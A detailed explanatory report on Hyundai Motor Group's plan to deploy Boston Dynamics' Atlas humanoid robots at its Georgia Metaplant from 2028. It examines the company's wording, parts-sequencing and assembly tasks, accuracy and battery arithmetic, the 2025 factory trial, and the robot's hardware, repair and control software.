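# Hyundai Motor Group's plan to put Atlas humanoid robots to work at its Georgia Metaplant by 2028

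## What Hyundai announced, and the companies and factory involved

Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean company that makes Hyundai, Kia and Genesis cars, plans to put humanoid robots to work in its newest American car factory from 2028. Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in spaces built for people. The robot Hyundai plans to use, Atlas, comes from Boston Dynamics, a robotics firm in Waltham, Massachusetts, that the group controls. The factory, Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America (the Metaplant, or HMGMA), is in Bryan County, Georgia, about 20 miles outside Savannah.

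The group presented the plan on January 5, 2026 at CES, the annual technology trade show in Las Vegas. In its release, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) promised to start Atlas in 2028 on "processes with proven safety and quality benefits", giving parts sequencing as an example. This means picking parts from storage and setting them out in the order the cars on the line will need them. By 2030 the group expects to use Atlas for component assembly too, and later for work with repetitive motions, heavy loads and "other complex operations". It will extend Atlas to entire production sites only as the robot performs well on the processes it already has, which the group calls "process-by-process validation". Hyundai published no threshold for good performance, so the group alone will judge when a process has passed.

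Hyundai's start date is less precise than most headlines suggested. In its January release, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) wrote "beginning in 2028" in the body but "by 2028" in the summary, which could strictly mean before the year begins. *Hyundai reshapes vehicle production at Metaplant America*, an article in the trade magazine Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, gives a narrower date, January 2028. The most recent company statement is also the most cautious. At its investor day on August 26, 2026, Hyundai Motor Company (2026) said that it "aims to deploy" Atlas at the Metaplant "from 2028", so a first robot in December 2028 would still be on time. The group did not specify in the January release how many robots the Georgia plant would get, so a handful would be as consistent with the announcement as several hundred.

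### The group and its robot company

Hyundai Motor Group is a family of companies under one executive chair, Euisun Chung. It includes Hyundai Motor Company, its sister firm Kia and the premium brand Genesis, according to KED Global, a Korean business news service. Other affiliates make parts, steel and seats, move freight and build factory equipment. The group sells more than seven million vehicles a year. Both the group and Hyundai Motor Company have made statements about Atlas. The group made the promises at CES, and Hyundai Motor Company, whose chief executive is José Muñoz, gave the August update.

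The January plan divides the work among the group's affiliates. Hyundai Motor and Kia provide the factories, process control and production data. Hyundai Mobis, the parts maker, works with Boston Dynamics on actuators, each of which combines a motor, gearing and electronics to move one robot joint. Hyundai Glovis handles logistics and the supply chain.

Several of these companies already work on the Georgia site. According to Hyundai Motor Group (2025), Mobis has its largest plant in the world there, connected directly to the car factory, and makes battery systems and cockpit, front-end, chassis and electric drive modules. Hyundai Transys makes seats, and Hyundai Steel processes steel plate. Glovis runs the Consolidation Center, which delivers parts to the line just in time. A good share of what reaches the Metaplant's assembly line therefore comes from, or passes through, a sister company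 on the same campus. That should make it easier to adapt containers and delivery routes to robots than if the parts came from outside suppliers, though Hyundai has not made this argument.

Boston Dynamics has been building robots for more than 30 years and sells two, Spot and Stretch. Spot is a four-legged robot about the size of a dog that carries cameras and sensors around industrial sites, and customers use it in more than 40 countries. Stretch unloads boxes in warehouses, and Hyundai Motor Group says it has unloaded more than 20 million since its launch in 2023. Both are built for a narrower range of tasks than Atlas, which had no commercial record when Hyundai announced its plan.

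### Atlas before 2026

The first Atlas was a hydraulic research robot, which used pumped fluid to move its joints. Boston Dynamics developed it with money from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and showed it in 2013. Over the next decade, Boston Dynamics made it famous with videos of it running, jumping and doing backflips. The company never sold it commercially.

In April 2024 Boston Dynamics retired its hydraulic Atlas and released an electric robot under the same name. The company said it would begin testing the new robot with Hyundai and a few other partners in 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Hyundai to buy ‘tens of thousands’ of Boston Dynamics robots* (2025). The article included a photograph of Atlas gripping a car part during trials at Hyundai. In the week the article was published, Boston Dynamics (2025) still described Atlas as a platform "currently in development",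 alongside Spot and Stretch, which it was already supplying to customers.

Nine months later, at CES in Las Vegas in January, Hyundai presented the product version, the model built for customers. It distinguished this version from the prototype, which it called a research model for testing the abilities that later products will need. The live demonstrations on Hyundai's stand used the prototype, but the capabilities the group advertised, such as learning most tasks in under a day, are those of the product version. The demonstrations are therefore only indirect evidence of what the product version can do. Also at CES, Boston Dynamics announced a partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on AI models for controlling humanoids.

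### The Metaplant in 2026

Hyundai agreed with the State of Georgia in May 2022 to build the factory, Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America, and broke ground that October. The first car, an electric Hyundai Ioniq 5, left the line on October 3, 2024, and the factory held its grand opening on March 26, 2025. The project cost $7.6 billion, or $12.6 billion including the group's battery ventures in the state. It is the largest economic development project Georgia has ever recruited, *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* reported in August (Hansen (2026), in *Hyundai weighs expanding Georgia factory, which could top Tesla for capacity*).

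The factory now builds three models. The electric Ioniq 9 joined the Ioniq 5 in 2025, and in the spring of 2026 Kia began making the plant's first hybrid, a version of its Sportage. *At the Hyundai Metaplant, manufacturing grows to three models — and counting* (Van Brimmer, 2026) described two assembly lines, one shared by all three models and one for the Ioniq 5 alone. The Sportage also required a second weld line, with hundreds of robots that Hyundai installed in December 2025 and switched on in May. In June the plant still ran a single shift, but managers expected to add a second in the fall and a third by 2028, when they want to run around the clock. Hyundai eventually plans to build ten or more electric and hybrid models there.

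Hyundai has repeatedly raised its capacity figures for the plant. Bynum (2025) reported in *Hyundai celebrates opening of new $7.6 billion EV plant in Georgia* that the plant could build 300,000 cars a year when it opened, and that the group had announced an increase to 500,000. Hyundai Motor Company (2025) gave a date of 2028 and a cost of $2.7 billion for the extra 200,000. In June 2026 Chris Susock, the plant's chief manufacturing officer, told Van Brimmer that the target had risen to 580,000. In August Muñoz spoke of 700,000 to 800,000 by 2028, which would make the Metaplant the largest car assembly plant in the United States, ahead of Tesla's in Fremont, California, but a spokesperson told Hansen that the company had made no final decision. Days later Hyundai Motor Company described the first 200,000 of the increase as "previously announced, but uninstalled", so actual capacity was presumably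 still near 300,000.

Hyundai wants Atlas at work by 2028, the same year it plans to finish a large expansion of the factory and go to three shifts. Engineers can plan the new lines for the robot from the start, but they would have to integrate it while also enlarging the factory.

Atlas will join many other robots at the Metaplant. *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything* (Hansen, July 2026) describes a May 2026 tour on which automated sleds carried stamped metal to rows of fixed robotic arms, which lifted doors and bolted parts into place. Mobile robots carry cars through the last stage of assembly, and parking robots move them in the assembly shop. Spot, a robot dog, walks the weld shop and inspects the outside of car bodies. It unsettles some newcomers, so the state-funded training program for new hires includes time to get used to it, according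 to *Can man and (dog) robot work together?* (Van Brimmer, 2026).

Brent Stubbs, the plant's chief administrative officer, told Hansen that most general assembly shops have about 30 robots and the Metaplant's has more than 300. Carmakers have always found general assembly, when a painted body receives its seats, wiring, trim and other parts, the hardest stage to automate. At the opening, Hyundai said automation in the assembly shop was "nearly double" the level at the group's other plants. That figure probably measures the share of the work that is automated rather than the number of robots. Both figures come from the company.

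Stubbs counted 500 people in general assembly, and the plant as a whole had more than 3,800 employees at the end of 2025. Hansen saw some workers supervising machines from tablets while others worked seat belts into position or checked that buttons had snapped into place. Jerald Roach, who heads general assembly, told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that robots with cameras are well suited to placing a component precisely on the car and to repetitive tasks beyond human physical limits. He credited the plant's results to choosing the right applications. Fixed robots thus already do much of the work that suits them, and a humanoid has to prove useful for the remaining tasks.

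### What "software-defined factory" means in practice

Hyundai calls the Metaplant a software-defined factory, the group's own term for a plant whose machines it runs and improves through shared data and software. In a conventional plant, ordering, parts delivery and assembly tend to have separate control systems. Hyundai says the Metaplant uses one flow of live data for everything from the customer's order through purchasing and logistics to production. In Assembly's *Hyundai reveals smart manufacturing technologies*, a Hyundai manager said the goal was to base decisions on data and software, making production more flexible.

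A private 5G network covers the site. Private LTE & 5G's *Hyundai Opens America's Largest Smart Factory with AI and Private 5G* lists mobile robots, camera systems, stock-counting drones and a digital command center among the network's applications. The drones monitor inventory in the Glovis Consolidation Center, while forecasting software estimates what the line will need next. Hyundai Motor Group says on its website that it also uses AI to find cracks in panels, adjust the gaps around doors and check whether a component has been fitted.

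Hyundai first tried many of these systems at its innovation center in Singapore, a small factory. One is a "digital twin", a 3D virtual copy of the factory in which staff can watch current operations and simulate future ones, according to Hyundai Motor Group's *A twin factory in a virtual digital space* (2023). The company has said that 60% of the Singapore innovations now operate in Georgia, a figure that Automotive Manufacturing Solutions repeated. A percentage of innovations is hard to interpret, and nearly all public information about how well the system works comes from Hyundai.

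The idea still matters for Atlas because a robot that sorts parts has to know which car comes next and what that car needs, and a plant that already tracks both can supply that information. It also matters because the group plans to use factory data to retrain the robots. Under the January plan, it will combine records from the working factory with training data from a new Robot Metaplant Application Center (RMAC), where Atlas learns and undergoes tests before it goes to a production line.

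### What was new in January

Boston Dynamics had already promised Atlas to the Georgia Metaplant on April 3, 2025, a week after the plant's grand opening. It announced that Hyundai Motor Group would buy "tens of thousands of robots in the next few years" and that Atlas would go to the plant "in the future", but gave no year, task or quantity for the Atlas deployment. Two weeks later, the group described the plan more modestly, writing that the plant would "pilot" the robot.

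Hyundai, which already used Spot, had not said which robots it would buy, and news outlets gave different accounts. The heise online article *Hyundai wants to buy tens of thousands of Atlas robots* described them all as humanoids, while Robotics 24/7's *Hyundai to deploy Boston Dynamics humanoids, quadrupeds* (2025) described a mix of Atlas and Spot. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia emerges as key hub for Hyundai's electric vehicle and robotics manufacturing* reported that many of the robots would be built in Georgia, although the April release did not specify where they would be made.

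The group had already announced the American robot factory in August 2025, when it raised its planned US investment from $21 billion to $26 billion. Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Invest $26 Billion in U.S. Over Four Years* gave the factory's capacity as 30,000 robots a year, including Atlas, Spot and Stretch. When the figure came up again at CES in January, Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* counted all 30,000 as Atlas robots and placed the factory at the Metaplant. Hyundai's release refers only to "robot units" and doesn't specify where in the United States the factory will be. In April 2026, Chung spoke of 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2030 rather than 2028, according to Asia Business Daily's *Euisun Chung* (2026).

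The January announcement added a target year, a first task, a second stage, a training center and a version of the robot meant for sale to the group's earlier statements. Outsiders can check these parts of the plan. The group's commitment on quantity, however, became weaker. In 2025 it said it would buy "tens of thousands" of robots. In January it used the same figure for Atlas specifically, but as the demand it expects its rollout to generate.

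### The commitments and their wording

| Commitment | Date of statement | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of work at the Metaplant | April 3, 2025 | "will also be deployed at HMGMA in the future" | Boston Dynamics |
| | January 5, 2026 | "by 2028 for sequencing tasks"; elsewhere "beginning in 2028" | Hyundai Motor Group |
| | August 26, 2026 | "aims to deploy"; "from 2028" | Hyundai Motor Company |
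| Assembly | January 5, 2026 | "By 2030, applications will extend to component assembly" | Hyundai Motor Group |
| Production capacity | January 5, 2026 | by 2028, a system "capable of manufacturing 30,000 robot units annually" | Hyundai Motor Group |
| | August 26, 2026 | "begins in 2028 with 30,000 units of annual capacity" | Hyundai Motor Company |
| Training center (RMAC) | January 5, 2026 | "set to open in 2026, in the U.S." | Hyundai Motor Group |
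| | August 26, 2026 | "opened in the United States in June"; "will expand ten-fold by the end of the year" | Hyundai Motor Company |

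## The work Atlas is meant to do: sorting parts first, assembly later

The first job Hyundai has planned for Atlas is parts sequencing, in which workers sort parts beforehand for the people who fit them to the cars. Carmakers need this because they build many different cars on the same line. One car may need a black roof rack, the next a silver one, and the next none. In a fast plant, the people fitting those parts have about a minute with each car and can't go looking for the right one.

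Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behavior for Atlas, said in Boston Dynamics' webinar *Trends in Robotics* that a modern car plant makes about 1,000 cars a day. He said a single line may carry five to ten models, each with thousands of parts, several trim levels and perhaps 20 colors. The Metaplant has less variety because it makes three models, but each model Hyundai adds will bring more variants to sort.

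### How sequencing works

The work begins with the build order, the list of cars the line is about to make. A factory keeps this list in its production software, known as a manufacturing execution system. Boston Dynamics said in January 2026 that Orbit, its software for managing robots, can connect Atlas to such systems and also supports barcode scanning and radio tags. In the Association for Advancing Automation's *Aya Durbin on What It Will Actually Take to Deploy Atlas* (2026), the robot's director of product gave an example of the instructions Atlas would receive. The customer's system names a part variant, its location on the floor and the slot on a dolly where it belongs. Atlas doesn't have to work out the order itself. It uses AI to find the part, grip it and put it in the right place.

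Suppliers ship the parts in containers that each hold a single variant, according to *Getting Real with Humanoids*, a blog post by Zachary Jackowski, the general manager for Atlas. Today a person takes parts from these containers and arranges them on a wheeled rack, called a dolly, in the order the line will need them. The full dolly then goes to the side of the line, where the installer takes the next part as each car arrives. The layout of the work area keeps changing as new containers come in and full dollies go out.

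Picking a part out of a container is difficult. Jackowski described parts sitting in dark compartments with walls that block the view, some close to the floor and others at the top of the container. If Atlas is a couple of centimeters off when placing a part, the part may jam or fall, according to Boston Dynamics' *Making Atlas See the World*. The robot also has to handle empty containers and parts without barcodes.

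A mistake is easier to fix the sooner someone notices it. A worker who spots a wrong part on the dolly can swap it in seconds. If the installer finds it, the plant has to fetch another part in a hurry, let the car go on without one for later repair, or stop the line. At one car a minute, a five-minute stop means five fewer cars and leaves everyone on the line idle. Skipping a slot can be worse than picking one wrong part, because every part that follows may then be one car out of place. A dolly that arrives late also leaves installers without the parts they need.

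### Why Hyundai starts there

Jackowski called the job monotonous and hard on the body, with a lot of lifting, squatting and twisting while holding heavy parts such as suspension struts. Durbin said operations managers had told her about hiring people for similar work who quit after two weeks. Both work for the company that sells Atlas, but high turnover in heavy, repetitive jobs is plausible.

Sequencing also suits a robot that is still unreliable, because the work can be done away from the moving line. Atlas can fill each dolly before the line needs it. If the robot drops a part or stops temporarily, the line keeps running as long as another full dolly is in reserve. A person or a camera can also check each dolly before it leaves. Safety is easier too. Rodriguez told the Boston Dynamics webinar that factories let the company start with robots that stay away from people, or stop when someone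 comes close, and take on more complicated situations later.

The company also has a research motive. Durbin said in the same webinar that the parts Atlas now sorts are the same ones workers fit on the assembly line. What the robot learns about gripping a strut or an engine cover should therefore help when it has to install one.

For a part with only a few variants, a simpler machine, such as a fixed arm with a camera, could fill the dolly. Rodriguez acknowledged that the technology to automate many factory tasks already exists and that the obstacle is mostly economic. Fixed automation needs special grippers and holders for particular parts, which becomes too expensive with thousands of parts. That is a good argument against fixed arms, but it doesn't rule out an arm on a wheeled base, which could also move between containers. Hyundai Motor Group had the components for such a machine on its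 stand at CES in January, where its affiliate Hyundai Wia showed a mobile robot and a collaborative arm, a type made to work near people.

Durbin agreed that robots don't need legs in many workplaces, but she and Rodriguez argued that a robot with legs has a slimmer body and can turn faster in a tight space. Rodriguez said that a wheeled base with the same abilities would need about as many actuators. Durbin's main argument was that one body able to work anywhere a person can saves the company from designing a new robot for each job.

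Sequencing alone is not a strong case for using a humanoid. The Metaplant is a new factory with polished, level floors, and a two-armed robot on wheels could probably reach most of the same containers. Legs make more sense if Atlas later works in more awkward places, so Hyundai's choice of a humanoid for the first job depends a good deal on the jobs planned for later.

### How accurate the robot has to be

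Suppose a line builds one car a minute over two eight-hour shifts, and Atlas supplies one part for each car. Atlas then supplies 960 parts a day. If it gets 99% of them right, about ten cars a day will have a wrong or missing part. At 99.9%, the number falls to about one.

Hyundai does not appear to have published the Metaplant's line rate. Autoline, a program about the car industry, reported after a visit that the lines moved "at a snail's pace" and that the plant did not expect to reach full speed until 2028. Fortune (2025) reported an annual capacity of 300,000 cars when the plant opened, which gives a rough idea of full speed. Over 250 working days, that is 1,200 cars a day for the whole plant, or 75 an hour with two eight-hour shifts. Hyundai's larger targets for 2028 would raise the daily number, though it would then be spread across more lines and shifts.

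| Parts placed correctly | Errors a day at 960 parts | Errors a day at 1,200 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 12 |
| 99.7% | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 99.9% | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The middle row uses Rodriguez's figure of 99.7% reliability for today's factory lines. He did not define reliability, which could mean the share of time a machine is running rather than the share of parts it handles correctly. He said that reaching this level was the one problem for which Boston Dynamics might not yet have a really good solution. The company was not yet selling Atlas then, and it has had time to improve since.

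Errors add up quickly once robots supply more than one part per car. If each car needs 20 sequenced parts, each has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, only about 82% of cars would get all 20 right (0.99^20). Out of 960 cars a day, about 175 would have at least one wrong part. At 99.9% accuracy, about 19 would.

These figures include only the errors that reach the line. If Atlas drops a part, picks it up and puts it in the correct slot, the drop isn't counted. But a single robot that supplies one part to each car has an average of 60 seconds to find, carry and place it, including any retries, so a robot that puts every part in the correct slot could still be too slow to keep up.

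### The 2025 test at the Metaplant

Boston Dynamics practiced sequencing in its laboratory for about a year before it tried the task in Georgia. In an October 2024 video, Atlas moved engine covers between containers without remote control or pre-set movements. It once got the angle wrong while loading a cover, according to Popular Science's *Oh good, the humanoid robots are working on their own*. In March 2025 the company showed the robot filling a parts cart after being told what the finished cart should contain and where the parts were. Oitzman (2025), in *Behind the scenes*, noticed that Atlas was sometimes unsteady when it moved heavy objects in and out of their places.

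Boston Dynamics' *Atlas Evolution from Research Robot to Industrial Humanoid* describes the team as "laser-focused" on sequencing that year. In July, Scott Kuindersma, who leads the company's robotics research, said a first proof of concept would take place at the Metaplant by the end of the year (Asia Economy's *Humanoid Robots Will Accelerate Labor Automation*).

Atlas's task in the test was to sort roof racks for the assembly line. The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* and The American Bazaar both date the test to October 2025. The robot was the research model, which is smaller than the version now intended for customers. Boston Dynamics invited *60 Minutes* to watch, according to CBS News' *Will AI-powered humanoid robots someday work alongside us?*, and CBS showed the test on January 4, 2026, the night before Hyundai presented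 its plan at CES.

Published accounts differ slightly on how much Atlas did alone. The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026) says it practiced "without human help" while workers looked on, and TTNews quoted a statement from the broadcast that the robot was "working autonomously". But heise's *Atlas sorts car parts*, which places the test in the factory's parts warehouse, says it worked "largely" without human assistance. All three outlets were reporting on the same broadcast, so heise may just have chosen a more cautious word. The difference matters a great deal to the business, because a robot that needs help once a shift could be useful, while one that needs it every ten minutes would keep a worker beside it.

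Asia Economy described the test differently, reporting in January that Atlas had lifted "objects and car bodies" at the plant. This is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps from the outlet's machine translation. A bare car body weighs several hundred kilograms, and Hyundai says even the product version can lift at most 50 kilograms.

Jackowski told CBS that this was the first time Atlas had been out of the laboratory doing real work. Boston Dynamics went further in its January announcement, describing Hyundai as a customer with "a completed deployment last year". Neither the announcement nor The Robot Report's account of the broadcast gives the robot's speed, failure rate or hours of operation. They also omit how many roof racks Atlas sorted, how many variants there were, and whether workers fitted any of them to cars for sale. Without those details, "deployment" is a generous word for what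 The Robot Report called practice. The test is good evidence that Atlas could sort at least one kind of part inside a real factory, but it shows little about how the robot would do over a full shift with no visitors.

Atlas has since moved on to other parts. In September, Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* that the robots at RMAC, the training center at the Metaplant, were learning to prepare materials and to sort parts in assembly order. A film that Boston Dynamics released at the end of that month shows Atlas lifting a wheel and tire in front of a car, carrying parts from a workbench and sharing the space with a second Atlas. A wheel is a better test of strength than a roof rack, but this was a company film, set in a copy of a production area with a car, shelves and workbenches. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes researchers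 standing beside the robots and following every movement on their monitors.

### Process-by-process validation

Hyundai plans to validate Atlas one process at a time, such as sequencing roof racks. Its condition for the first processes is "proven safety and quality benefits", which leaves out speed and cost, although a factory would be unlikely to keep a robot that failed on either. The wording also implies that the proof will exist before Atlas starts work in 2028, so it would have to come from RMAC or from trials like the one in October 2025. A training center can copy the factory's shelves and parts more easily than a late delivery, a damaged container or a rush at the end of a shift. Hyundai has not explained how much of the proof must come from the factory itself.

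Hyundai has not specified what results Atlas must achieve to pass. Durbin came closest to doing so in her interview with the Association for Advancing Automation. She would consider a deployment meaningful if the robot did hard work reliably, reached the required throughput and passed site acceptance testing, in which a customer checks on its own premises that a machine performs as agreed. She also wants customers to start earning a return in 2028. Site acceptance tests normally include numerical targets, so Hyundai and Boston Dynamics will presumably have to agree on some. Outsiders could judge the result if the companies published just the number of parts placed per hour, the number of errors that reached the line and how often a person had to step in.

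Durbin also described the 2028 plans more modestly than Hyundai, saying she expects to start "actual pilots" with customers that year. She noted that the word "launch" makes some people think of millions of robots and others think of two. She said she was comfortable with the date. In her view, Atlas can already do this type of work, and the company is now improving its performance, reliability and handling of exceptions. She said Boston Dynamics could run a pilot immediately but prefers to wait until the robot can do work difficult enough to prepare it for many similar tasks.

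Rodriguez described three phases in turning a robot into a product, and they help explain why a pilot might take a while. In the first, breakdowns limit how long the robot can stay with a customer. In the second, it stays for long periods, and the company learns which of its assumptions about the job were wrong. In the third, the company deploys thousands of robots and finds rare hardware faults that can take months to fix. Rodriguez put every humanoid then in existence, including Atlas, in the first phase. Hyundai's validation belongs mostly to the second, so the work in Georgia in 2028 will probably turn up problems nobody planned for.

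The method could also limit how fast Atlas spreads through the plant. If each process took a month to validate and Hyundai worked through them one at a time from January 2028, Atlas would be validated for 24 processes by the start of 2030, far fewer than a car factory has. Boston Dynamics expects each new task to take less training than the last, and Hyundai could validate several processes at once, but neither company has published a schedule.

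### Why assembly is harder

*공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다* (권, 2026), on the Korean news site Newsway, gives the most recent timetable and keeps Hyundai's 2030 date for component assembly. It adds a step in 2027, when the group is to finish preparing key robot parts for mass production, and describes the 2030 change as a move from carrying parts to precision assembly. Asia Economy wrote that assembly would begin "from 2030", which could mean up to a year later than Hyundai's "by 2030".

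Rodriguez described the kind of task he ultimately has in mind. A worker feels around in a bowl of bolts with one hand, picks one out, fits it to a driver in the other hand and screws it into the underside of a car's roof, perhaps while bracing against the car for balance. He called this the team's "lighthouse" and was convinced the hardware could do it. Durbin told potential customers not to start with screws in small spaces, because that would be much harder to make reliable than picking parts up and putting them down.

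Assembly is difficult largely because parts must fit together precisely. A slot on a dolly allows an error of a centimeter or so, but a bolt has to meet its hole to within about a millimeter and at the right angle. The robot's hand often blocks its cameras at the critical moment. People finish such a job by feel, and a robot similarly needs to sense and control force. Atlas has touch sensors on its fingers, but in CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot*, Kuindersma called precise control of the gripper's force "an interesting challenge". He saw a lot of room for improvement when a person guides the robot remotely to teach it. Rodriguez said in the webinar that the three-fingered hand was enough to grasp almost anything, and that the company was building more complex hands for tools, small objects and assembly.

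Assembly forces also affect the rest of the body. When Atlas pushes a clip into a door panel, the panel pushes back, and a robot on two feet has to shift its stance or lean to stay in place. The unsteadiness that Oitzman saw in the 2025 video came from similar forces traveling through the arms and shoulders into the spine. A slight wobble may only slow the robot down at a parts cart, but it could ruin both the bolt and the hole if it happens while Atlas is threading a bolt.

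Hansen saw people handling seat belts and buttons at the Metaplant, which suggests that machines still struggle with these parts. A seat belt is soft and changes shape whenever someone touches it, so a robot can't rely on finding it where it was a moment ago. Wiring and rubber seals pose the same problem. A button is rigid, but the only sign that it has gone in properly may be a small click that a worker feels or hears. Rodriguez said the feeling of clicking something into place is one of the things Atlas should know before it arrives at a job.

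Hyundai's leaders told Hansen in 2026 that the need for this human touch would not, and could not, change anytime soon. The group's target for assembly was then less than four years away. The most sensible way to reconcile the two is probably that Atlas will take over only a few assembly jobs by 2030 and people will keep the rest.

Assembly is harder than sorting parts, partly because the line moves. A dolly stands still while Atlas fills it, but a car normally keeps moving while people work on it. The robot would have to walk along with the car, do its job within about a minute and get out of the next worker's way. The line has no reserve of finished work, so a delay at one station soon delays everyone. There are also many more people around. Boston Dynamics designed Atlas to pause when someone walks within a certain distance. That might happen a few times an hour in a parts store, but in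 a crowded assembly shop a robot that paused for everyone would get little done.

Machine tending, in which a robot loads a part into a machine and takes it out, is one of the jobs that fall between sequencing and assembly in difficulty. Boston Dynamics lists it among the tasks Atlas is ready for. The robot has to place the part more precisely than on a dolly, but the machine stays in place and does the exacting work. Machine tending would be a natural second job for Atlas, although Hyundai has not given a date for it.

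The group also has not defined "component assembly". The term could mean fitting parts inside a moving car or joining two parts on a bench before they reach the line. Bench work would keep Atlas away from the moving car and most of the workers, and it would still count as assembly under the wording of the 2030 goal.

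## The Atlas robot and its safety around people

Boston Dynamics made Atlas big so that it could do heavy, repetitive factory work, and gave up on making it suit homes as well. The product version stands 1.9 meters tall and weighs 90 kilograms. In a July 2026 company webinar, Mario Bollini, Boston Dynamics' director of human-robot interaction, called it probably one of the largest and heaviest humanoids in the world. Its size and strength also make it more dangerous to people nearby, especially if it falls.

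### What each feature does on a factory floor

Most of Atlas's published figures come from its sales sheet, Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026). It lists 56 degrees of freedom, or independent ways the robot can move. Boston Dynamics describes the joints as fully rotational, while The Asia Business Daily (2026) wrote that most of them can turn all the way round. To move a part from a container to a dolly behind them, a person has to turn their feet, but Atlas can spin its torso or reverse its legs and walk the other way. This saves a few seconds per part, which matters in a job that allows about a minute for each car.

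The robot's reach is 2.3 meters, presumably the height its hands can get to, since an arm that long would exceed the robot's height. Durbin told the Association for Advancing Automation that not every task needs such a tall robot, but she didn't want one that would need a stepladder for the top shelf. She also wanted arms long enough to reach the back of a pallet.

Atlas can lift 50 kilograms briefly, 30 kilograms repeatedly and 20 kilograms with one hand. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends that a person lift no more than 23 kilograms in ideal conditions, and less when lifts are awkward or frequent. Durbin wants Atlas to move containers weighing 50 to 60 pounds (23 to 27 kilograms), which workers are supposed to move with a lifting aid but often don't. Atlas should be able to lift these repeatedly, but only with both hands.

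Atlas's hands have touch sensors in the palms and fingers for when the cameras can't see the part they are handling. The cameras are in the head and cover all directions. According to Vision Systems Design's *Inside Atlas* (2026), the head can also tilt so the cameras can see the robot's feet or a high shelf.

Atlas has an IP67 rating, which means dust cannot get in and the robot should survive brief immersion in a meter of water. Workers in a car plant can therefore hose or wipe it clean. It works at temperatures from -20 to 40 °C, enough for an unheated warehouse in winter or a hot Georgia afternoon. The upper limit matters because the joints have no fans. In a March 2026 webinar, Boston Dynamics engineers said the robot's only fan is in its head, and that metal fins on the arms and legs carry away the motors' heat. Leaving out fans removes parts that can break but creates hot surfaces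 that people shouldn't touch.

### How it differs from the prototype

Boston Dynamics (2026) confirmed that only the prototype moved on stage at CES. According to The Decoder, the research model that sorted roof racks in Georgia was 1.75 meters tall and weighed 90 kilograms. The product version is 15 centimeters taller and has the same stated weight.

The larger difference is that the engineers built the prototype for performance alone, while the product also had to be easy to manufacture and repair, change its own batteries, and keep people's fingers out of its joints. They wanted a gap of at least an inch wherever a hand might get caught, which made the robot taller and wider. They offset the knees and elbows to the side for the same reason, which gives Atlas its slightly odd outline.

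The design of Atlas's product version is still changing. In March the engineer in charge of the robot's computers said that the head was in its fifth iteration and that a sixth and seventh would certainly follow before the product shipped. The company also expects to change the hardware over the next couple of versions as it learns from early installations. The robots that start work in Georgia in 2028 may therefore differ from the one on the sales sheet, so a safety assessment of today's Atlas would not automatically apply to them.

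### Batteries

Atlas runs for about four hours on a charge. When power gets low, it walks to a charging station and replaces its two batteries one at a time, so the other can keep it running, then goes back to work. Boston Dynamics considered a built-in battery with fast charging, but a fleet of robots charging that way would have drawn too much power at once.

In its January product announcement, Boston Dynamics said a battery swap takes less than three minutes. A robot that stops for three minutes after every 240 minutes of work loses 3/243 of its time, or 1.2%, which is about six minutes in an eight-hour shift. If the battery station is 60 meters away and Atlas walks at one meter per second, the round trip adds two minutes and the loss rises to 2%.

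Two other figures make the calculation less favorable. According to the sales sheet, the battery lasts only two hours with heavy lifting, which is the work Boston Dynamics wants Atlas to do. In June, Durbin gave the swap time as "within five minutes" rather than three.

| Running time | Swap | Walk, both ways | Share of time lost | Loss in an 8-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3 min | none | 1.2% | 6 min |
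| 4 hours | 3 min | 2 min | 2.0% | 10 min |
| 4 hours | 5 min | 2 min | 2.8% | 14 min |
| 2 hours | 3 min | 2 min | 4.0% | 19 min |
| 2 hours | 5 min | 2 min | 5.5% | 26 min |

Even the time lost in the last row is shorter than a half-hour lunch break, so battery changes are unlikely to determine whether Atlas is worth having. The interruptions do need planning, because on a line that builds a car a minute, Atlas has to prepare seven parts before a seven-minute absence or another robot has to supply them. Recharging takes an hour and a half, less than either running time, so the fresh batteries should be ready when the robot comes back for them.

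### Repair

A technician can replace any of Atlas's limbs in under five minutes, according to Boston Dynamics. The left and right arms are the same part, and so are the left and right legs. A factory can therefore keep one spare arm for either side and repair the damaged one after the robot is back at work. The limb joints use two types of motor, so repairs require few spares as well.

This matters because a robot with many motors will break down fairly often even if each motor is good. The engineers gave the example of a robot with ten actuators of one type and about 13 of another. If each lasts 20,000 hours on average, one of the 23 will fail about every 870 hours, or every five weeks in a plant that runs around the clock. The plant could lose a week of work in every six if it has to send the robot back to Massachusetts each time, but only minutes per failure if it can change the limb on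 site.

Using few unique parts also helps the company learn faster, because it tests more than 20 near-identical actuators with every robot it builds. But a design fault in one type of motor would affect several joints in every robot in the fleet.

The five minutes probably cover only swapping the limb. Before that, someone has to notice the fault, bring the robot to a safe position and cut its power. Afterward, someone has to check that the new limb moves correctly. Boston Dynamics plans to train and certify customers' maintenance staff to do this work. It designed Atlas to work continuously for at least three years, and Bollini expects customers to keep robots running longer by replacing motors and connectors as they wear out.

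### Control modes and Orbit

Atlas has three control modes. In autonomous mode, the normal one for production, it does its assigned work without a person steering it. A worker can also use a tablet to drive it, for example out of an aisle after a fault. In teleoperation, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot's body in real time, mainly to record training examples.

Boston Dynamics' Orbit software passes build orders to Atlas and can also take work from a warehouse management system, which tracks stock. Supervisors use Orbit to assign work, watch the robots remotely and compare their performance. A plant can run it in the cloud or on its own computers. The Metaplant already uses Spot, which works with the same software, so Hyundai will have a head start. But Durbin warned that connecting a robot to a customer's systems normally takes the customer's IT staff "months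 and months".

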